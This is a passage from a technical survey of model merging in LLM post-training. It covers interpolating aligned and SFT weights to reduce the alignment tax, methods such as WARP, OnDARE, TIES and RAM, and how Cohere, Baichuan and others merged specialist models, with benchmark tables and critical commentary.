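Suppose alignment raises the average reward from 0 to 1 and lowers a reading score from 60 to 50. Suppose also that each measure changes slowly near the model that does best on it, with a reward of $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ and a reading score of $60-10\alpha^2$.

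| $\alpha$ | Reward | Reading score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 60.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 59.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 57.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 54.4 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50.0 |

The halfway model keeps 75% of the reward and has 25% of the reading loss. If both measures changed linearly, it would have half of each. The benefit depends entirely on how the two curves bend, and a merged model can also do worse than a straight line would give, as Su and colleagues' merged image reward model did on visual reasoning.

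The KL divergence usually bends the right way. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a standard approximation in which a small weight change $\delta$ produces a divergence of

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\, \delta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to its weights. Shrinking the change to $\alpha\delta$ therefore multiplies the divergence by $\alpha^2$, while a small change in reward shrinks roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the policy keeps about 30% of the reward gain with 9% of the divergence. Long reinforcement-learning runs can move a policy too far for this approximation to be accurate.

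### Measuring the alignment tax

Stopping training early also gives a model that earns less reward but loses less of its earlier ability, so interpolation is useful only if it offers a better tradeoff. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* compared the two methods, along with most of the other standard remedies.

The team started with OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and ran SFT followed by ten rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the model learned from the best of 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts. As the reward rose, scores on French-to-English translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first, then fell.

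The remedies included early stopping, LoRA, penalties for moving the weights, and a penalty for predictions that differed from the SFT model's. All of them reduced the alignment tax but lost some reward. Interpolating between the SFT model and the aligned one gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. It also beat raising the KL coefficient in PPO. The team tried coefficients from 0.05 to 0.2 and went no lower because PPO then tended to collapse before reaching its best reward.

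Another remedy is to mix pretraining text into alignment training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. This did better than interpolation on reading comprehension but worse on translation and common sense, even with four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. The pretraining text came to 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.13% of OpenLLaMA's pretraining data, so it probably contained little that was relevant to some abilities. Interpolation needs no pretraining text, which most developers of open-weight models don't release.

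*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* recommends $\alpha = 0.2$ and reports that this value reduced the tax without hurting alignment. By the paper's formula, this value keeps only a fifth of the change that alignment made, so it would be surprising if reward did not fall. The coefficient may have been reversed somewhere. Trying several values is safer than copying this one, and the only extra work is evaluating each merged model.

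### Averaging some layers more than others

The same team divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time, keeping the aligned weights in the other two. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the model's pre-alignment abilities, so at least part of the alignment tax was not needed to achieve the reward.

The team explains this with a simplified model in which each network relies on a set of features, any of which can fail. When two networks perform similar tasks using entirely different features, their average does as well as a network with twice as many features. Averaging adds nothing when the networks use the same features or when the tasks are unrelated. Early layers handle things like the meaning of words, which both translation and chat need, so the two tasks are similar at those layers. The argument concerns classifiers with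 a single layer of features and is only suggestive for a deep language model.

*Heterogeneous model averaging* uses this idea by giving each of the three groups of layers its own coefficient. The developer fixes the mean of the three coefficients, which sets roughly how much alignment to keep. The method then adjusts the individual coefficients to make high-reward answers from the aligned model as likely as possible. It needs no data for the abilities it is meant to protect. Dividing the layers into six or nine groups worked slightly less well than three, probably because the coefficients overfitted the reward.

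The team also applied the method to two public chat models trained with DPO. The win rates are against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| After averaging | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| After averaging | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

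Every score improved, most by about a point or less. The comparison doesn't include the models before DPO, so it doesn't show what share of the lost performance averaging recovered.

### A tax that appears during SFT

Abilities can also decline before any preference training. In *Disperse-Then-Merge*, Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 models on increasingly large portions of a public instruction dataset of about 326,000 examples. Scores on MMLU and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, rose quickly and then slipped as the data grew.

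They tested two common explanations for the decline, but neither removing low-quality examples nor mixing in an equal amount of pretraining text stopped it. They suspected instead that the model was learning peculiarities of the dataset. Early in training, the loss fell about equally on training examples and held-out ones. By the end, it was falling nearly 20 times as fast on the training examples as on the held-out ones, and much of that improvement came from rare words and symbols.

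The remedy is to split the data at random into four parts, fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each, and average the four copies. Each copy picks up different peculiarities, and averaging weakens them. The total amount of training stays the same. The table compares this method with an ordinary model soup, whose members are all trained on the full dataset with different settings.

| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval | MT-Bench (chat) |
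|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.6 | 46.0 | 39.4 | 12.2 | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 18.5 | 49.7 | 42.8 | 17.7 | 4.86 |
| Average of runs on all the data | 19.0 | 50.2 | 42.9 | 14.0 | 5.04 |
| Average of runs on separate quarters | 20.6 | 50.4 | 44.5 | 18.3 | 5.19 |

Splitting the data helped on every test in the table, but some of the gains are tiny. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the rise from 17.7 to 18.3 means one more problem solved. The ordinary soup did better on a second chat test, Vicuna-bench, scoring 7.48 against 6.60. Fu and colleagues also tried grouping similar examples and merging with more elaborate methods, but found no clear advantage over random splits and a plain average.

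Ordinary SFT left Llama 2 well above its base model on all of these tests, so "tax" here means a fall from the best point reached during SFT. The main results don't include a model stopped at that point, which would have been a useful comparison. The evidence is stronger for Baichuan 2, also a 7-billion-parameter model, because SFT lowered its MMLU score below the base model's, from 54.3 to 52.2. The split-and-average method raised it to 53.9, recovering about four-fifths of the loss.

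The four Llama 2 copies shared nearly half of the MMLU errors that any of them made. The merged model correctly answered most of the questions that only one copy got wrong.

### When one merge gives up too much

*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives a less favorable account of interpolation. The Alibaba team trained three models with DPO on about 61,000 preference pairs, then merged each with the model it had started from. They also tested their own optimizer, OnDARE, which merges during training. The benchmark figures average seven categories of ability, including mathematics, code and reading, while AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 to judge the answers.

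| Model and measure | Before DPO | After DPO | DPO, then one linear merge | DPO with OnDARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 1.8B, benchmarks | 41.8 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B, AlpacaEval | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen1.5 7B, benchmarks | 57.3 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B, AlpacaEval | 10.7 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, benchmarks | 57.7 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | 22.9 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 25.7 |

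On both Qwen models, the single merge left the AlpacaEval score lower than it had been before DPO. On Llama 3, it kept DPO's AlpacaEval gain but lowered the benchmark average. DARE and TIES, which are more elaborate merging methods, also reduced AlpacaEval scores on the Qwen models but raised them slightly on Llama 3.

There was also little lost ability to recover. DPO left the benchmark average unchanged or higher on all three models, and scores fell in only some categories. For example, the smaller Qwen model dropped from 70.8 to 67.5 on agent tasks. OpenLLaMA's losses had been much clearer, but that experiment used a different training method, older tests and a weaker starting model. Developers should therefore measure the losses in their own model before merging, because merging may otherwise lower reward without recovering any ability.

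### Merging at every training step

Lu and colleagues reasoned that a merge after training can only choose among compromises between two finished models, while a merge during training can influence where the policy goes. Their optimizers combine each update with the SFT task vector $\tau$, the difference between the SFT model's weights and the pretrained model's. With $\Delta\theta_t$ for the ordinary update at step $t$, OnDARE uses

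$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{F}(\Delta\theta_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{F}(\tau)$$

The operator $\mathcal{F}$ keeps each entry with probability $p$ and sets the rest to zero. Each step thus applies a random part of the preference update and moves the weights very slightly in the direction SFT took. A related optimizer, OnTIES, keeps the largest entries instead of random ones. Where the update and the task vector have opposite signs, it uses only the one larger in magnitude.

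OnDARE had higher benchmark averages than plain DPO on all three models, by 0.5 to 1.3 points, and scored at least as well on both chat tests. Merging less often, at intervals of up to 200 steps, lowered MT-Bench scores toward those of ordinary training. Benchmark averages fell less, so frequent merging seems to matter more for reward than for preventing forgetting.

It is less clear whether the push toward SFT explains the gains. The best benchmark average came at $\alpha = 5\times10^{-7}$, and even over 10,000 steps, pushes of that size would add up to at most half a percent of the SFT task vector. Much of the effect could come from dropping updates at random, which an older method, ChildTuning, also does. But on Llama 3, ChildTuning raised the benchmark average by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.3 for OnDARE, so the push may contribute to the gains.

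The method also worked with KTO, an algorithm related to DPO. With IPO, another related algorithm, it raised MT-Bench scores but lowered the benchmark average by about a point. Lu and colleagues didn't test it with PPO. The method needs extra memory for the task vector, and setting $\alpha$ too high makes training unstable.

### WARP's three merges

Google DeepMind put all three kinds of average into one procedure for reinforcement learning. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, start several copies of the SFT model and repeat this cycle:

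1. *Train against a moving anchor.* Each copy learns by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty toward a moving average of its own weights, much like J-BOND's anchor. The penalty holds the copy close to the SFT model at first and gradually lets it move away.
2. *Merge the policies.* The copies see the prompts in different orders and so end up with different weights. Spherical interpolation combines their task vectors.
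3. *Move back toward the start.* The merged policy is interpolated with the model that began the cycle, usually keeping 30% of the change. The result starts the next cycle.

For two policies with task vectors $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ at an angle $\Omega$, spherical interpolation gives

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{init}} + \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_1 + \frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_2$$

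The angle between the policies' task vectors was close to 90 degrees. If both vectors have length 1, their plain average has length 0.71, so plain averaging loses nearly a third of the distance the policies moved from their starting weights. Spherical interpolation with $\lambda = 0.5$ keeps the length at 1 by multiplying each vector by 0.71 instead of 0.5. In the experiments, spherical interpolation reached a higher reward than either policy, with slightly more KL divergence. Plain averaging gained less reward but reduced the divergence.

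The second step merges the policies to find a better direction while preserving the length, and the third sets how far to go in that direction, giving up 70% of the length. As the quadratic approximation predicts, moving back reduced the KL divergence proportionally more than the reward. At the same divergence, the interpolated policies had higher rewards than checkpoints from the original runs, and merging up to five policies improved the results further.

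With the SFT model as a fixed anchor, the reward stopped rising early with a KL coefficient of 0.1, while the divergence reached 200 nats after about 1,000 steps with a coefficient of 0. The moving anchor with a coefficient of 0.1 avoided both problems. *EMA Policy Gradient* also uses a moving-average anchor. *Model Soup for Better RLHF* (Chegini, 2024) instead uses a model soup as PPO's reference model, and reports better results than ordinary PPO on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

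### How much WARP improved the model

Ramé and colleagues trained a Gemma model with about 7 billion parameters for five cycles, with two policies in each. They compared its answers side by side with those of other models. A score of 0 means equal, 0.5 means slightly better on average, and 1 means better.

| Gemma 7B version | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 release | 0.16 | 0.08 |
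| One policy with a moving anchor | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, first cycle | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, third cycle | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, fifth cycle | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The gains were modest and stopped after the third cycle. The first three cycles took 46,000 training steps across the two policies, about five times the 9,000 in an ordinary run. The comparison did not include a single policy trained for that long, so extra training may explain part of the improvement.

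The third-cycle model scored 66.8 on GSM8K, against 55.6 for Gemma 1.1, and 57.6 on MMLU, against 56.4. These scores don't measure recovered abilities, because Gemma 1.1 is a separately trained release and the SFT model's scores are missing. Ramé and colleagues use KL divergence from the SFT model to measure forgetting. But two policies with the same divergence can have lost very different abilities, so a developer worried about translation has to test it directly.

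### Averaging in Llama 3 and Command A

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta averaged models from experiments with different versions of the data or different training settings at each step of post-training. This resembles the original use of model soups, in which a developer averages runs that would otherwise be discarded after a search for good settings. Meta describes the practice in one sentence and gives no measured effect there.

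For Command A, Cohere found that averaging runs with different random seeds improved its multilingual specialist after SFT but not after preference tuning, possibly because preference tuning starts from a single model and changes it only a little. That would leave the runs too similar to gain much from averaging. WARP's policies, which did gain from merging after reinforcement learning, had trained for thousands of steps and moved in nearly perpendicular directions. Cohere's result concerns one specialist, so seed averaging after preference tuning may still help other models, but developers can't assume that a merge that helped at one stage will help at the next.

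The experiments with published measurements used models with at most 8 billion parameters, none of them trained to reason at length before answering. The coefficients from these experiments may not suit a reasoning model. A coefficient can be found the same way for any model, by interpolating at perhaps ten values of $\alpha$, measuring the reward and the threatened abilities at each, and confirming the chosen value on tests not used to choose it.

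## Merging specialist models into one

Developers also merge models that have learned different things. The merged model is meant to write code as well as the code specialist and handle harmful requests as well as the safety specialist, although neither was trained for both. Because the specialists were trained toward different goals, the changes to their weights are more likely to interfere with one another than those from two runs of the same training stage.

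The usual procedure has five steps:

1. *Train a shared starting model*, normally by SFT on general instructions. Every specialist begins as a copy of it, which keeps their weights close enough to average.
2. *Train the specialists in parallel*, each with its own data, settings and reward.
3. *Merge their weights.*
4. *Evaluate the result in every domain*, against both the specialist for that domain and the starting model.
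5. *Adjust* the merging coefficients, or retrain a specialist that causes trouble, and merge again.

### Formulas for combining specialists

Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights, $\theta_i$ the weights of specialist $i$, and $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$ its task vector. *Linear merging* takes a weighted average:

$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i = \theta_0 + \sum_i w_i\,\tau_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

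With three specialists and equal weights, each task vector has a coefficient of one third, so the merged model gets only a third of each specialist's changes. With six specialists, it gets a sixth. Raising one coefficient means lowering others.

*Task arithmetic* drops the requirement that the coefficients sum to one:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_i \tau_i$$

For three specialists, $\lambda = 1/3$ gives the plain average again, and $\lambda = 1$ adds every change in full.

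*TIES* adds rules for weights that several specialists changed. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, sets out its steps:

1. Keep only the largest entries of each task vector and set the rest to zero, which gives $\hat\tau_i$.
2. For each weight $j$, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total, $\gamma_j$.
3. Average the changes that have this sign, and ignore the others.

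If $A_j$ is the set of specialists whose change to weight $j$ has the sign $\gamma_j$, the merged weight is

$$\theta_j = \theta_{0,j} + \frac{\lambda}{|A_j|}\sum_{i\in A_j}\hat\tau_{i,j}$$

*DARE* thins out each task vector before another rule combines them. It sets each entry to zero with probability $p$ and enlarges the survivors:

$$\tilde\tau_{i,j} = \frac{m_{i,j}\,\tau_{i,j}}{1-p}, \qquad m_{i,j} = 1 \text{ with probability } 1-p, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

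*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when each change to a weight is dropped with probability $p$, dividing the remaining changes by $1-p$ keeps the expected size of each change the same. With $p = 0.9$, two specialists' changes to the same weight both survive only 1% of the time, so they rarely collide.

Suppose that specialists in code, mathematics and safety change three weights by the amounts below. TIES trims none of the changes and uses $\lambda = 1$.

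| Weight | Code | Mathematics | Safety | Plain average | Task arithmetic, $\lambda=1$ | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Only the code specialist changed weight A, and the plain average keeps a third of that change. Task arithmetic keeps all of it but triples the change that all three specialists made to weight B. TIES avoids both problems, but on weight C it discards the other two specialists' opposing changes because the code specialist's change is larger than theirs combined. With $p = 0.5$, DARE would turn the code specialist's change to weight A into either 0 or 1.2.

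*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows what such collisions do inside one linear layer. When a mathematics problem produces the input $x$, the mathematics specialist adds $\Delta_{\text{math}}\,x$ to the layer's original output, where $\Delta_{\text{math}}$ is its change to the layer's weights. Task arithmetic with $\lambda = 1$ also adds $\Delta_{\text{code}}\,x$ and $\Delta_{\text{safety}}\,x$, which are harmless only if the code and safety specialists' changes have little effect on that input. The plain average cuts all three terms to a third, including the wanted mathematics term.

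### How Cohere merged Command A

Cohere built Command A by merging one group of six specialists after SFT and a second group of six after a second round of training. Cohere calls the second group reinforcement-learning specialists in its overview, but says in its account of merging that they came from offline preference optimization. The second-round training it describes for code, mathematics, safety and multilingual tasks used fixed sets of answers. Command A is therefore weak evidence about merging models after long online reinforcement learning.

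The teams could work in parallel, and each could choose its own training settings and amount of data. This mattered because code and mathematics teams can generate large amounts of data automatically, while safety and retrieval depend more on human annotation. If the merged model is weak in one domain, Cohere can rebalance it by changing the merging weights, without more training.

Cohere used linear merging and searched for the weights by hand. When a merged model did poorly in one domain, the team raised the weight of that domain's specialist. It also tried small changes to the best combination so far. Testing every combination would be impractical, because six weights that sum to 1 can be set in 3,003 ways even in steps of 0.1. Raising a specialist's weight usually improved performance in its own domain, but the losses in other domains were much harder to predict.

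Spherical interpolation and task vectors did not significantly improve on linear merging. Linear merging is also easier to keep track of, because a merge of merges is still a single weighted average. If a code specialist is the average of two runs and has a weight of 0.2 in the final merge, each run has a weight of 0.1.

### Keeping specialists compatible

Cohere concluded that consistency between specialists mattered more than the peak skill of any one of them. It started all six from the same instruction-following model partly because some specialists use special tokens, such as those that mark a call to an external tool. If a specialist's training data lacks these tokens, their representations stay untrained. Merging the representations only from specialists that had trained them helped, but training them in the shared model first worked much better, even at lower quality. The shared model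 could also handle long inputs, an ability that later training tends to damage and that is hard to restore.

Cohere looked for conflicts between specialists by making *leave-one-out* merges, each of which omits one specialist. If code scores rise when the safety specialist is left out, it probably conflicts with the code specialist. Small differences in style or formatting between the specialists' shared data were enough to cause conflicts. Cohere therefore gave every specialist a little data from the other domains, which kept them compatible.

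Mathematics models with the highest reasoning scores sometimes made the combined model worse, so the best specialist in a domain was not always the best one to merge. Cohere first merged the mathematics candidates with instruction-following specialists and used the results to choose candidates for the larger merge.

### The cost of evaluation and how much skill survived

Merging six models of 111 billion parameters takes roughly as much arithmetic as generating six tokens with one of them. Evaluating the result takes far more computation, because the merged model has to answer every benchmark's prompts. Cohere used about 500 metrics in developing the final Command A and describes evaluation as a significant bottleneck, though it gives no cost figures. This makes merging methods with many settings less attractive, since each setting has to be tested.

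On the metrics that Cohere tracked during merging, the merged model scored on average 1.8% below the specialists. Most metrics stayed within 2.5% of the best specialist's score, and some improved. Merging preserved retrieval and general abilities best and code worst. Large changes to the merging weights changed a domain's performance by only 2% to 3%, and very few candidate merges did badly at anything.

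These figures are probably somewhat too favorable, because Cohere used the tracked metrics to choose the merge. They are also averages, so a 1.8% loss can include a much larger loss on a rarely tested skill. But a few SFT steps on the merged model, at a tenth to a twentieth of the normal learning rate, repaired much of the loss and brought many metrics up to the specialists' level or above it. Cohere suggests that merging preserves the skills but leaves the specialists' internal representations slightly mismatched, which a little training corrects.

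### Merging at Baichuan and elsewhere

Cohere planned its specialist models from the start, whereas the Chinese developer Baichuan chose its specialists from existing checkpoints. *Nova* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Baichuan's experiments with data, settings and regularization had produced many fine-tuned checkpoints, and that a checkpoint that improved in one domain often got worse in another. Baichuan therefore selected the best checkpoint for each domain and merged them.

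Baichuan compared linear merging, task arithmetic and Model Stock. Model Stock averages the task vectors, then pulls the result back toward the starting model by an amount that depends on the angles between the vectors. The merged models were usually more balanced across domains, and Model Stock consistently gave the best overall results, though Lin and colleagues give no scores for these comparisons. Cohere did not report testing Model Stock, so its preference for linear merging doesn't contradict Baichuan's finding.

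Baichuan also ran reinforcement learning on merged models. Many developers add an SFT loss during reinforcement learning to protect earlier abilities, but Baichuan found that on a merged model, this loss pulled the policy toward an ordinary SFT model and undid the effects of the merge. Baichuan replaced it with a penalty for differing from the merged model's own predictions on the SFT data. This protects what the merge produced, including abilities that are missing from the SFT answers.

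More recently, developers have merged specialists trained with online reinforcement learning. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's self-hosted model that combines three GRPO specialists, in instruction following, function calling and general tasks. Long training in a single domain had lowered general scores, so none of the specialists was fit for release on its own. The developers merged two specialists by spherical interpolation and then added the general one. The order matters because, if both steps use equal coefficients, the model added last gets about half the total weight. Polishing the merged model slightly lowered its scores for instruction following and function calling, whereas Cohere found that polishing recovered abilities lost in merging.

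Developers have also merged much larger models after reinforcement learning. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes a 560-billion-parameter reasoning model merged from specialists in science and mathematics, coding, and agent tasks. Its developers call the result nearly Pareto-optimal, meaning that hardly any ability could improve without another getting worse. This would be very hard to demonstrate, because the claim covers every model they could have built instead.

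### How reinforcement learning changes the weights

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights much less than SFT does. In *Enough is as good as a feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same tasks with different methods and measured the length of their task vectors. On mathematics, the length was 6.50 after SFT, 2.36 after rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 0.78 after reinforcement learning.

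They give two reasons why reinforcement learning makes smaller updates than SFT. A policy that learns from its own answers already assigns them fairly high probability, so the updates are small. Reinforcement learning also multiplies each update by the advantage, which shrinks as the policy becomes reliable. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and the reward is 0 or 1, the average size of the advantage is at most $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This limit is 0.5 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 0.1 when it succeeds 99% of the time. SFT has no such factor, so it continues to move the policy toward its example answers.

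Reinforcement learning also leaves many weights practically unchanged. Wu and colleagues counted the weights that had moved by less than 0.00001 in public 7-billion-parameter models. These made up 47% to 86% of the weights in three models trained with reinforcement learning and 2% to 22% in three trained with supervised fine-tuning.

As a result, a weight has often changed in only one specialist, like weight A in the example, and averaging dilutes that change. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied three agents trained from Qwen2.5 7B. Training had changed 3.2% of the coding agent's weights, 46.2% of the tool-use agent's and 54.3% of the long-context memory agent's. Adding only the changes unique to one agent improved performance in that agent's domain and hardly affected the others. Shrinking these changes to a third of their size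 sharply reduced performance.

The paper's method, RAM, averages the changes to a weight if at least two agents changed it, and keeps the change in full if only one did. RAM+ enlarges these single-agent changes by up to 20%. The table averages the paper's four test scores in each domain.

| Model | Coding | Tool use | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
| Specialist for the domain | 40.7 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
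| Task arithmetic | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 |
| TIES | 41.5 | 62.4 | 76.2 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 41.2 | 73.6 | 75.2 |
| RAM | 41.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| RAM+ | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 |

Every method kept the coding agent's skill, and the large differences were in tool use. Some of these differences are less certain than they look. On one tool-use test, RAM+ scored 70.8% and the specialist 58.3%, but scores come in steps of 1/24, so the gap is probably three problems. Dilution also depends on the coefficient, because task arithmetic with $\lambda = 1$ would fully keep a change made by only one specialist.

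### Rounding can erase a merge

Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant bits. Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning typically moves a weight by only about one step between neighboring bfloat16 values. If one of three specialists raises a weight by one step, the plain average rises by a third of a step, and rounding restores the original value. If two specialists raise it, the average rises by two thirds of a step and rounds up to a full step. Rounding therefore turns the average into something like a majority vote, which removes the changes that only one specialist made.

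Yang and colleagues store merged models in 32-bit format and evaluate them in float16, which has three more bits of precision than bfloat16. Changing the format can itself shift accuracy, so a fair comparison should test the specialists and the merged model in the same format.

### Conflicting evidence after reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues argue that models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable problems suffer from a "sparsity curse". The training changes few of each model's weights, and the changes in different models lie in nearly perpendicular directions. The team interprets these changes as separate, fragile shortcuts that averaging breaks. They merged pairs of public 7-billion-parameter mathematics models with five existing methods. On the MATH benchmark, the individual models scored 72.5% to 80.1%, while the merged ones scored 46.7% to 66.0%, below the 71.5% scored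 by the model they had all started from.

Merging SFT models gave mixed results. A linear merge of two 7-billion-parameter SFT models scored 13 points above their average on MATH, but only 0.4 points above the better of the two. On the easier GSM8K problems, the same merge scored 94.2%, compared with 86.8% for the better model. Merging two smaller SFT models produced a score below their average on MATH with every method.

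The tests may also have missed some correct answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter coding model in the study scored 57.3% on MATH but only 4.8% on GSM8K, which is hard to explain by ability alone. If merging changed how models presented their answers, some of the measured damage could be due to formatting. Dilution by itself should leave a merged model's score between those of its starting model and the specialists, not below all of them.

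Wu and colleagues propose SAR-Merging as a remedy. Where two models changed a weight in opposite directions, it keeps the change from the model whose predictions are more sensitive to that weight. Elsewhere it adds the changes, then randomly drops some of the small ones that only one model made. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter merges scored between 68.5% and 70.8% on MATH, much higher than with the other methods but still below the starting model.

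Ren and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a more controlled experiment. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on each of five tasks, once with SFT and once with GRPO, and merged the resulting specialists in pairs. The table shows each task's score, averaged over the pairs that include its specialist.

| | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Puzzles | Ranking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
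| SFT specialists | 61.9 | 60.5 | 63.9 | 86.2 | 52.8 | 65.1 |
| SFT, plain average | 52.0 | 56.0 | 49.2 | 30.8 | 51.6 | 47.9 |
| SFT, TIES | 56.8 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 | 51.3 | 49.9 |
| GRPO specialists | 64.6 | 65.6 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 55.7 | 72.2 |
| GRPO, plain average | 62.1 | 61.7 | 84.4 | 37.8 | 54.4 | 60.1 |
| GRPO, TIES | 63.3 | 64.3 | 90.0 | 64.6 | 53.1 | 67.1 |

When merged with TIES, the GRPO models lost 7% of their average score and the SFT models lost 23%. The paper gives 19% for SFT because it uses a specialist average of 61.5, which doesn't match the specialists' five scores. Logic puzzles account for most of the loss in both groups. Reinforcement learning showed the same advantage over SFT with two other algorithms and with two other base models, one of which has 24 billion parameters.

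Ren and colleagues also changed the weights at random by as much as merging had. This hardly hurt either kind of model, so the damage to the SFT models came from the direction of the other task's changes. Learning from wrong answers also helped the reinforcement-learning models withstand merging. They lost more performance when merged if the team had removed those answers from the training updates.

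Perpendicular task vectors can't explain both results. Wu and colleagues see them as the cause of the damage, while Ren and colleagues take them as a sign that tasks don't conflict. WARP's policies were also nearly perpendicular, and merging them raised their reward. McClendon measured a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.10 between two agents trained with reinforcement learning on easier and harder tasks, and found no significant loss from merging them. That test had only 168 tasks, so it could have missed a moderate loss. For these agents, TIES and RAM+ differed by a net of one task. The two agents' changes agreed in sign about as often as expected by chance, so TIES often selected between unrelated changes by size alone.

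Training history is a more plausible explanation. The models in *Sparsity Curse* came from different teams with different data and algorithms, and most pairs had learned the same subject separately. Ren and colleagues trained all their specialists themselves from one base. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also reports good results from merging four specialists that started from the same SFT model and separately learned mathematics, code, science and instruction following. The specialists averaged 66.6 on their own subjects, while the merged models averaged 67.3 with task arithmetic ($\lambda = 1$) and 67.5 with TIES.

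Within those averages, task arithmetic lowered the mathematics score from 81.8 to 78.9 and the code score from 66.9 to 64.5, while raising the science score from 50.4 to 54.1. Its scores come from the best of the coefficients that Zhang and colleagues tried, which favors the method. No experiment has yet merged coordinated and uncoordinated specialists under otherwise equal conditions, so the role of training history remains a hypothesis.

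### Merging with the specialists' own answers

All of these formulas except SAR-Merging look only at the weights. Yang and colleagues also use the inputs that each layer receives. They choose the merged layer that best reproduces every specialist's output on that specialist's own inputs. With $G_i$ for the average of $xx^{\top}$ over specialist $i$'s inputs, the solution is

$$W = W_0 + \Big(\sum_i \Delta_i G_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i G_i\Big)^{-1}$$

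where $W_0$ is the layer's starting weight matrix. If all specialists receive the same kinds of input, this is the plain average. If their inputs have no directions in common, each specialist's output survives exactly. Real specialists fall in between, and the formula gives each one more influence over the inputs it encounters most.

The procedure needs no training, despite the word "distillation" in the paper's title. The mathematics and code specialists, both trained from Olmo 3 7B by reinforcement learning, each answered 256 problems. The team kept 175 mathematics answers and 92 code answers that were correct and complete. They then ran each specialist once over its own retained answers and solved the equation for every layer.

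| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.4 | 10.0 | 45.7 | 44.2 | 31.6 |
| Mathematics specialist | 91.8 | 43.3 | 71.3 | 62.4 | 59.8 |
| Code specialist | 85.6 | 30.0 | 86.0 | 69.3 | 53.6 |
| Merged model | 90.8 | 38.3 | 84.1 | 67.5 | 61.1 |

Filtering the answers was essential. A few mathematics answers repeated themselves in a loop up to the length limit, and they contained such a large share of all tokens that they dominated the averages. With these answers included, the merged model did no better than task arithmetic on AIME 2025. After they were removed, it matched the mathematics specialist when both ran in the same number format.

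## Merging compared with distillation and joint reinforcement learning

Merging specialist models by averaging their weights takes far less compute than training one model on every domain or distilling the specialists into a single student model. Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about how much these alternatives improve the resulting model.

### Joint and sequential reinforcement learning

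*Joint reinforcement learning* trains one policy on batches that mix prompts from all domains, with a separate reward for each domain. The developer doesn't have to train specialist models and then combine them. But updates for one domain can undo progress in another, and a faulty reward in one domain can force a restart of the whole run.

*Sequential training* takes the domains one after another, so each stage can have its own settings. Its main risk is that the model forgets earlier skills. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model on mathematics, search, retail customer service and instruction following, in that order. Its score on the 2026 AIME rose from 6.5 to 25.8 in the first stage and slipped to 23.3 after the search stage. The retail stage lowered it to 6.0, below its starting point, and the last stage raised it only to 10.2. The damage depended heavily on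 which skill came next, but the team tested only one order, so another might have preserved more.

### SFT on the specialists' answers

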